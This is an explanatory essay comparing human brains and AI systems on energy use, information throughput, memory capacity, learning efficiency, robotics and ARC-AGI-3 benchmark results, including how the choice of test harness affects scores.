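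The brain uses 20 watts. If matching it takes an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, a computer as efficient as El Capitan would need about 17 megawatts, which makes the brain appear nearly a million times as efficient. Twenty Rubin chips reach the same rate on paper with about 40 kilowatts, which reduces the brain's advantage to a factor of 2,000. If 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, computing at the chips' efficiency would take only 40 watts, twice what the brain uses.

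### An hour of thought and an AI response

Comparing the energy a brain and a computer use on the same task avoids counting the brain's operations, but the result depends on the task. Sandberg's example is adding up a list of a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour. The brain uses 20 watt-hours in that time, or 72,000 joules. If a computer needs 1.3 nanojoules to fetch the numbers for each addition, it uses about 1.3 millionths of a joule for the whole list, more than 50 billion times less. However, the brain did not evolve for this task or for long multiplication.

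Writing is a fairer test. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, based on measurements in its own data centres that included idle machines and cooling but not training. Two months earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, without publishing a method. By Google's figure, the energy the brain uses in an hour would power about 83 responses, and the 100 watt-hours used by the whole body would power more than 400.

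If a person takes ten minutes to write an answer that a chatbot could produce equally well, the person's brain uses 3.3 watt-hours and their whole body about 17. The chatbot uses one-fourteenth as much energy as the brain and one-seventieth as much as the body. If someone then spends five minutes checking the chatbot's answer, their brain uses another 1.7 watt-hours, seven times as much as the chatbot used to produce it. The belief that AI needs vastly more energy than a person is therefore wrong for short pieces of writing.

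Long jobs can reverse the result. An AI agent working on a programming task may call its model hundreds of times, and a thousand calls at 0.24 watt-hours each would use 240 watt-hours. The energy used per person also depends on how many people share a chip. A Rubin chip draws about two kilowatts, as much as 100 brains or 20 bodies. If it served 100 people at once, each person's share would equal the consumption of one brain, not counting cooling and the rest of the server.

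### Twenty years of food and a training run

At an event in India in February 2026, Altman responded to criticism of AI's energy use. According to press reports, he said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, because a person needs about twenty years of life, and all the food eaten in that time, to become smart. He also counted the evolution of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived. He thought it was fair to compare the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer the same question, and said AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

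Twenty years at 20 watts comes to about 3.5 megawatt-hours for the brain, and at 100 watts to 17.5 megawatt-hours for the body. Both are slight simplifications, because a child's body uses less than an adult's and its brain takes a larger share. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calculated that one megawatt-hour would run a brain for six years, or train the language model BERT for 80 hours on 64 graphics processors. BERT had only about 10⁸ weights. Sharma compares the power of a current training run to that of a small city for weeks at a time. If a run draws 100 megawatts for 100 days, it uses

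100 megawatts × 2,400 hours = 240,000 megawatt-hours

which is as much as 68,000 brains, or almost 14,000 whole bodies, use in twenty years.

The energy used to train a model and to raise a person is spread over very different amounts of work. If the model produces a trillion responses before the company replaces it, training adds 0.24 watt-hours to each, about as much as generating the response uses. If it produces only ten billion, training adds 24 watt-hours to each. The energy used in a person's upbringing is spread over one working life, perhaps 80,000 hours over 40 years, and adds about 220 watt-hours of food energy to each hour.

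The table compares an hour of human work with the same work by an AI system, assuming the work takes 100 responses. That number is a guess and would vary greatly between jobs.

| What the comparison includes | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Person: only the extra energy of concentrating, at 5 per cent above rest | 1 |
| Person: the brain during that hour | 20 |
| Person: the whole body during that hour | 100 |
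| Person: the body all year round, shared among 2,000 working hours | 440 |
| Person: the same, plus twenty years of growing up | 660 |
| AI: the responses | 24 |
| AI: the responses and training, over a trillion responses | 48 |
| AI: the responses and training, over ten billion responses | 2,400 |

Someone can make the comparison favor the person by counting only the brain's energy and including the model's training, or favor the model by counting the energy used over a person's whole life and leaving training out. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The table also omits the energy used to farm the food and manufacture the chips.

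The right boundary depends on the decision being made. A company that wants to know how much a new AI service will add to electricity demand should count the electricity used for training and responses. It should not subtract the energy in its employees' food, because they will eat whether or not the service exists. This is the main practical weakness of Altman's comparison. By Sharma's figures, the world's data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024, mostly for purposes other than AI. The brains of 8.1 billion people draw about 160 gigawatts, but more efficient machines would not reduce that amount.

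Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, replied that he did not want to see a world that equates a piece of technology with a human being. His objection is moral and does not change the arithmetic, but it does show why the word "train" is odd here. Parents do not feed a child for twenty years to get answers, so it is misleading to count all that food as energy used to produce a worker.

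Altman's point about evolution also applies to language models, because they learn from text written by people who had to evolve, grow up and eat. If the energy used by past generations counts toward a human's answer, it also counts toward a model's.

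## How fast the brain handles information and how much it stores

Researchers can measure how much information a person takes in and puts out in bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected such measurements for activities from typing to video games. They concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about 10⁹.

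### Typing, cubes and cards

An information rate measures how much uncertainty a person's actions remove each second. If someone could do any of eight equally likely things next, finding out which one they do provides three bits, because 2³ is 8. Predictable actions provide less. For actions with different probabilities p, the average information is the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Only differences that matter to the task count. A typist may press a key for 91 milliseconds or 92, but the text comes out the same, so Zheng and Meister treat this variation as noise. They define the information rate as

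I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of a person's possible actions in one second. H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for an observer who knows the context C, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, this observer can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all the information in the keystrokes counts toward the typist's information rate.

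An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters per word and one bit per character, the rate is

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

One bit per character is low because English is easy to predict. If thirty keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost five bits, but a reader who has seen "the next let" can guess the rest of the word. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which corresponds to about 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

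Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement, because the fingers might be the only slow part. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, so the rate was 65 / 5.5, or 11.8 bits per second. In the memory contest Speed Cards, the record holder in 2018 memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was 17.7 bits per second.

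The figure of ten bits per second is a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. The survey gives higher rates for reading (28 to 45 bits per second), speech (39) and recognising objects (30 to 50), though the speech figure still includes some of the redundancy in language.

### A billion bits from the eyes

The sensory figure comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to colour and fine detail. One human cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about six million of them:

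270 × 6,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second

The retina then compresses the signal. With strong stimulation, the optic nerve can carry about 10⁸ bits per second, since each of its million fibres fires some 50 times a second at roughly two bits per spike. Zheng and Meister compare the 10⁹ bits per second that enter the eye with the 10 bits per second that come out as behaviour, and suggest that this ratio of 10⁸ may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. In Caltech's press article *Thinking Slowly*, Meister speaks of a trillion bits from the senses, a thousand times the figure in the paper.

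The ratio is inflated because Zheng and Meister removed the redundancy of English from their figure for typing but did not remove redundancy from their figure for the eye. They used the most that the cones could transmit, although neighbouring cones usually receive almost the same light and most scenes change little from one moment to the next. Video compression removes much of this redundancy, and streaming a high-definition film takes about five million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). If that is closer to the useful content of a visual scene, the ratio is about 500,000, which is still very large. This is only a rough illustration, since compression also discards detail that viewers would not notice.

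Many people feel that they take in far more than 10 bits per second, because everything in front of them looks sharp and colourful. Zheng and Meister attribute this feeling to an illusion psychologists call subjective inflation. Detailed vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze, and the rest seems detailed because a person can look there at any time. A reader can test this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to identify the letters far to either side.

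### The control of movement

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out fast, unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei had already told the press that the findings on conscious tasks were "airtight" but that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

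The nervous system makes many corrections without conscious choice. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019) gives the example of someone running down a bumpy trail while watching a moving target. The visual cortex steers the eyes towards the target after a delay of about 100 milliseconds. Circuits in the brainstem compensate for sudden head movements within milliseconds, and the spinal cord keeps the runner stable. Even when vision guides a movement, correcting it is faster than starting it. In *Rapid Feedback Responses Arise From Precomputed Gains*, Franklin puts the time from a visual signal to muscle activity at 150 milliseconds for a new movement and 100 milliseconds for a correction.

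It is harder to say how many bits these corrections add. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, tried describing posture. It took 14 groups of joints, allowed each one ten positions and sampled them ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation treats the joints as independent, which is like assuming that every key on a keyboard is equally likely to be pressed. In normal walking, the position of one leg is a good guide to the position of the other, and each step resembles the last, so the true rate could be much lower than 465. It could also be higher during a fall or a difficult climb, when movements are less predictable and ten positions per joint are too few.

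Some evidence in Zheng and Meister's paper bears on the reply. In laboratory tests of rapid arm movements between targets, practised people reached only 10 to 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also analysed measurements of a tethered fly that twisted, presumably by reflex, to follow a rotating scene, and found a rate of 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about such a scene. But these tests covered only one limb and one direction of turning, while a person who stumbles has to coordinate the whole body.

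Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are therefore right that 10 bits per second is not the output of the entire nervous system. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the figure more narrowly, as the rate at which people make high-level choices within a task. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides on a few turns a second, and the precise finger movements that carry out each turn are not counted. Under that definition, the figure and the reply are compatible. The reply also leaves most of the gap between input and output unexplained, because even if unconscious control raised the output to 1,000 bits per second, the senses would still take in a million times as much by Zheng and Meister's figures.

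### A chess program's output

A system can do a great deal of computing to produce only a few bits, so the brain's low output does not show that it computes little. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most about five bits. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. If it took three minutes over a move, it examined as many as 36 billion positions to produce less than 0.03 bits per second. A program that always played the first legal move on its list would also produce at most about five bits per move, with almost no calculation.

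The same applies to the brain. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person who produces 10 bits per second uses the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations per bit. That ratio is reasonable for a device that has to find a good answer among a huge number of bad ones, though it would be absurd for one that only passed messages along.

Zheng and Meister accept that sensory processing needs many neurons, but they are puzzled that the parts of the brain that make decisions have so many. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, uses 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to a choice among 1,000 categories, or 10 bits. A few square millimetres of cortex contain as many neurons. A fruit fly can fly, navigate and court with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 flies. Yet people follow one conversation at a time, and even chess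 grandmasters consider moves one after another.

One of Zheng and Meister's suggestions is that these neurons switch the brain between thousands of small tasks. Making tea involves 45 of them, and a driver alternates every few moments between judging distances and reading signs. Laboratory experiments would miss this switching because the animals in them usually repeat one simple choice. The idea is speculative, but it could explain why a brain would need so many neurons to do one thing at a time.

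#### Whether thoughts outrun speech

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he believes that fingers are too slow to express what the brain is thinking. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any implant, which would give him no advantage over a telephone. Implants have not yet tested this limit. One that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one that decodes attempted speech reaches 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. Both are for people with paralysis, and the quality of the decoding limits their speed. Jiang points out that all existing measurements of behaviour come from people using their natural bodies, so nobody knows whether a faster internal stream of plans or meanings exists.

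Machines have no comparable limit. A language model that writes 100 words a second would produce 500 bits per second by the method used for typing, 50 times the typist's rate, and its operator can run thousands of copies. In StarCraft tournaments, the organisers have to limit AI players to a rate of action that people can sustain. People who think of human thought as extremely fast overestimate the brain in this respect. But speed of output is a poor guide to ability, since a bad writer can be as fast as a good one.

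### Bits per synapse

A low information rate also limits how much a person can learn, and so how much they can remember. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories mainly by changing the strength of its synapses, so estimates of its physical storage capacity depend on how many different strengths a synapse can have.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used the sizes of synapses, which correlate strongly with their strength, to estimate how much information a synapse can store. They reconstructed a tiny piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, from electron microscope images. In a few places, a single axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had experienced the same activity on each side, so a perfectly precise learning process should have made them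 the same size, and any difference between them measures how imprecise the process is.

The heads of the dendritic spines in each pair typically differed by only about 8 per cent, while the largest heads in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that at least 26 distinguishable sizes fit into this range. To fit 26 sizes, each has to be about 18 per cent larger than the one before, or roughly twice the typical error. The information is then

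log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

Because synapses respond unreliably to single spikes, the cell would have to average its activity over several minutes to set a size this precisely.

Later studies have mostly found less information per synapse. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied the method to another part of the rat hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, and found 2.7 bits per synapse, or 3.7 after strengthening the connections with electrical stimulation. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues reanalysed the original region with a different statistical method and found 24 synapse sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse.

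A 2022 study of mouse visual cortex by Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues raises a more serious doubt. They found that the sizes of synapses between certain pyramidal cells are well described by two states, large and small, plus continuous variation. When two synapses connected the same pair of cells, their states usually matched, but the continuous variation did not. If only the state records what the cells have learned, each of these synapses stores about one bit.

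All of these measurements come from rodents. Applying the highest one to the whole human brain gives

4.7 bits × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. At one bit per synapse, it would be 12 to 125 terabytes.

Other published capacities vary much more widely. *Evolution of the human brain*, a 2014 review, cites about 1.25 terabytes. Sharma uses 1,000 terabytes and says Bartol's group found 4.7 "states" per synapse, which would hold only 2.2 bits. At the high end, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* arrives at 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes by counting patterns of spikes in a model network, though nobody has shown that a brain can store and recall so many patterns. Even with 10¹⁵ synapses, that is about 7,500 bytes per synapse, more than 12,000 times what Bartol and colleagues measured.

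Memories may also be stored somewhere other than in synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, gives several reasons to doubt synaptic storage. For example, fruit fly larvae can learn to avoid a smell and still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis breaks down the synapses involved. Cook speculates that the cell nucleus stores memories through the same machinery that keeps a skin cell a skin cell. There is much less evidence for this than for synaptic storage, but if Cook is right, counting synapses does not measure how much the brain can store.

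### What people can be shown to remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured memory from behaviour rather than by counting synapses. He estimated that a normal adult retains around 10⁹ bits of information from experience, or about 125 megabytes.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. People who had never seen the material often took the same test, which showed how many answers came from guessing. If someone looks at a picture for five seconds and can later reliably pick it out from 1,024 equally plausible ones, they have retained 10 bits, or two per second of viewing.

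Landauer found that people add close to two bits per second to memory for every kind of material. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day is awake for about 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds in 70 years, so this rate would give about 3 × 10⁹ bits before any forgetting. Landauer also used measured rates of forgetting, and checked the result against the knowledge that various tasks require.

Zheng and Meister use a similar method and get a somewhat higher limit. At 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, a person would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Adding every letter of the human genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes. That is far more than anyone could remember, but only a ten-thousandth of their estimate of the synapses' storage capacity.

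### Why the estimates differ so much

The synapses could hold between 470,000 and 4.7 million times as much as Landauer found. Part of this gap arises because a network cannot use all of its physical capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*, a 2014 study, distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what the network itself can store and safely retrieve. For example, a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, has N neurons, each connected to all the others. It can store about 0.138N random patterns of N bits before they interfere too much to be recalled. Its roughly N² connections therefore hold about 0.138N² bits, or a seventh of a bit each. If the brain were equally inefficient, its usable capacity would be about 34 times smaller than 4.7 bits per synapse suggests.

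Redundancy probably accounts for more of the difference. Most dendritic spines in the hippocampus disappear within a few weeks, according to Cook, while memories can last for decades. A memory that depended on one set of synapses there would be lost with them, so the brain presumably spreads its memories over many synapses or copies them elsewhere. If it stored everything 100 times, an illustrative number, redundancy and interference together would account for a factor of 3,400, leaving a difference of about 140 to 1,400 times.

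Some of the rest is knowledge that the tests did not measure. Merkle notes that Landauer's figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also omits much of what people learn without noticing, such as how to recognise a friend's walk. Landauer pointed out the limits of his result in the title of a later article, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). In the original paper, he had speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to store its memories.

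Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to lines whose orientations covered a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, a change of only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a weak basis for a general limit because the calculation covers a single statistic of a deliberately simple environment, whereas an ordinary cat also has to learn the appearance of places, objects and other animals.

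The brain might also learn from input that people never consciously take in. A network that learns by predicting its next input, as language models do with text, can learn from everything it senses, including what it cannot report. If one in every 100,000 bits passing through an optic nerve left a lasting trace, the brain would gain 1,000 bits per second. Over two billion seconds, it would store 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes. Nobody has measured that fraction, so Zheng and Meister's five gigabytes is a limit only on what people can consciously take in, and they may learn far more.

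### The storage of a language model

Researchers can measure both the physical and the usable size of a language model's memory. The largest models have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, which take up 200 gigabytes to 2 terabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much small language models can recall by training them on invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the facts contained. They reported in 2024 that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about one bit after 100 times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues reported about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. At two bits per parameter, the largest models could hold 25 to 250 gigabytes of facts.

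| What the estimate counts | Bits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| What people retain in memory tests | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Conscious intake over 100 years, plus the genome | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 gigabytes |
| Facts a large language model could recall | 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² | 25 to 250 gigabytes |
| A large language model's parameters | 1.6 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹³ | 200 gigabytes to 2 terabytes |
| The brain's synapses, at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 60 to 600 terabytes |

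The brain's hardware has 30 to 3,000 times as much storage as the model's. This comparison is useful to someone who wants to copy a brain's synapses into a computer, but it does not show that a person knows more than the model. The model can recall 200 to 2,000 times as much as the person. That supports Hinton's claim that models fit more knowledge into each connection, at least for knowledge that people can state or recognise in a test.

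Some comparisons mix hardware with knowledge, such as comparing the brain's synapses with the facts a model can recall, or Landauer's figure with the size of a model's parameter file. These can make the brain look up to 24,000 times larger than the model or up to 16,000 times smaller.

Even the comparison of recall is uneven. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of repetitions to reach two bits per parameter, while the people in Landauer's experiments often saw the material only once. Two bits per parameter is also a maximum for invented facts, and a working model has to use some of its parameters for grammar, translation and programming.

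## What brains and AI systems achieve, and from how much experience

People need fewer repetitions than language models to remember a fact. This is a difference in sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. By Mordecki's counts, a large model trains on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

The lower figure for people is more realistic. If someone hears or reads 15,000 words a day, the total after 20 years is

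15,000 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ words

Reaching 10⁹ words would take about 137,000 a day, or 15 hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute. A large model therefore gets roughly 100,000 times as much text as most people do.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the person and the model end up with different skills. The model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, a range of skills that nobody learns from 10⁸ words. The ratio also ignores what people learn without words.

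### What a child sees

Yann LeCun tried to count the rest of a child's experience in posts on social media in 2024. He allowed ten bytes per second for each of the two million or so fibres in the optic nerves, and estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes × 16,000 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A model trained on 10¹³ word fragments, at two bytes each, takes in 2 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data as the largest language models, and that text alone would not produce human-level intelligence. If his count is the right one, it is also an argument against the claim that the brain learns more efficiently from data, since the child has had more data than the model.

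But the result depends almost entirely on what one counts. The table compares his figure with two others. One uses the data rate of a streamed film (five million bits per second), and the other uses Zheng and Meister's estimate of what people consciously take in (10 bits per second).

| Measure of the child's experience | Bytes by age four | Compared with the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the optic nerves carry | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
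| The same hours as compressed video | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 times as much |
| Conscious intake | 7 × 10⁷ | 280,000 times less |

Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of this visual input, so most of the bytes in the top row can't be necessary for language. The figure in the bottom row is probably too low, since it leaves out unconscious learning.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child sometimes wore between the ages of six months and two years, along with transcripts of what people said. The network then had to pick which of four pictures matched a word. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A two-year-old can do much more, but the network had only about 1 per cent of the child's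 waking hours and no special built-in knowledge of objects or words.

### Evolution as earlier training

A child is born with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and some people regard this as a long first round of training. On this view, childhood resembles fine-tuning, the short training that adapts an already trained model to a new job. It would then be unfair to compare a child's 10⁸ words with all the text that a model needs when it starts from random weights.

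The neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained why this analogy cannot be exact in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). Evolution can pass on its results only through the genome, which has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four possible letters, so each holds two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

To list the brain's wiring, one would have to name the target of every connection. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections need

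10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the roughly 7,000 connections in the worm *C. elegans* take about 60,000 bits to list, and its genome could hold that list thousands of times over.

Zador still gives evolution a large role. He thinks most of what animals do is innate, and points out that many can walk or hunt soon after birth. In his view, the genome holds compact rules for growing a brain, and its limited size, which he calls the "genomic bottleneck", favours rules that work in many situations. A short rule such as "connect to cells that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field" can set up millions of useful connections.

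Evolution resembles training in that it tested an enormous number of designs, but it could pass on far less information. The parameters of the largest language models take up between 270 and 2,700 times as much storage space as the whole human genome. Children don't inherit a vocabulary or facts such as the capital of France. They do inherit a good learning system and some expectations about objects, faces and space, but nobody knows how much these reduce the experience they need. Models also benefit from researchers' decades-long search for network designs that learn well.

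### Models trained on a child's ration of words

Another way to compare efficiency is to give a model no more words than a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), one track allows fewer than 100 million words and a stricter one fewer than 10 million. The organisers want to find more efficient training methods and learn about how children acquire language.

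Many of the tests are about grammar. BLiMP, for example, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Small models do well at this. After the first challenge, the organisers reported that the winning entries had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner in the stricter track as a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, and which adjusted its choice of words to hide as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese.

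These results weaken the claim that machines need trillions of words to learn a language. The earlier paper *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Yian Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models learn most of the grammar it tested from 10 to 100 million words, but need far more for common-sense knowledge. Much of the gap between 100 million and 10 trillion words is therefore probably due to models learning about the world from text, while children can learn about it by looking and touching.

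The small models still fall well short of a child, and their training is less childlike than it sounds:

- They may read the whole collection ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. A child hears most sentences once.
- The rules do not limit computation. After the 2024 challenge, the organisers found that entries which used more of it tended to score higher.
- Only 39 per cent of the text in the first challenge was the kind of language that children meet, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The rest included material such as Wikipedia.
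- The models are poor at conversation. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither training on dialogue nor a system of rewards inspired by child development solved this.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises a more basic problem with using these models to explain human learning. When a model has so little data, its behaviour depends mostly on its design and starting settings, so a good score may show that the engineers chose a suitable design without showing that children learn in a similar way.

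### Moravec's paradox in 2026

In the 1980s, Hans Moravec noticed that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, yet could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined animals' perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly developed and feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard. This supports Dettmers's point that people forget to count perceptual and motor skills.

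Another explanation is the difference in available data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but there are few recordings of what a hand feels when it picks up a wet plate. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different forecasts because companies can collect more data from robots.

The gap was still obvious in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to favour human experts. The same index found that robots fail at about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

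In November the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. Each model wrote code to direct the robot and had five practice runs per task. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and played a toy piano perfectly. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack in total. The main difficulty was grasping. The robot lifted boxes only by squeezing them between its palms.

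This test may understate machines' abilities, because the models had learned mainly from text and pictures and had little practice with that body. Systems built for robots do better. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a shirt, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Holson had warned in IEEE Spectrum that a robot that folds laundry cannot necessarily do other chores, because folding suits current methods. A successful demonstration is also weak evidence of how often the robot would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

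Using a computer was once another good example of Moravec's paradox, since it involves finding buttons on a screen and clicking in the right place. When Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced the OSWorld test in 2024, people completed about 72 per cent of its tasks and the best AI system completed 12 per cent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had scored 75 per cent on a corrected version, and by September the company was advertising GPT-6 Astra as the world's best model for computer use. The paradox has therefore largely disappeared for work on a screen, though it still holds for manual tasks.

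### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

A test of learning has to use tasks that nobody has practised. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols so that knowledge from books is of little use.

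The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which makes it a measure of sample efficiency within each game. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

score = (h / a)²

with a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

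When the test came out in March 2026, the foundation reported that humans could solve every game, while the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Taken at face value, these results put the human brain far ahead of AI on this test.

Some of the gap came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and records what has happened. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model then had to work out the game again each time from its past actions and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

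ARC Prize later began to report scores for both kinds of set-up. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter lets a model use its own company's system for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other two models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site.

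| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal gives the highest standard score as 81.2 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.2, so later models have closed part of the gap. But the choice of harness can still move a score by 30 points or more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Smaller models still do badly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent and Inkling 2 Small, released in November, at 2.55 per cent.

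The standard harness is a sensible way to compare companies, but the adapter is fairer for a comparison with people, because a person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to software designed for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

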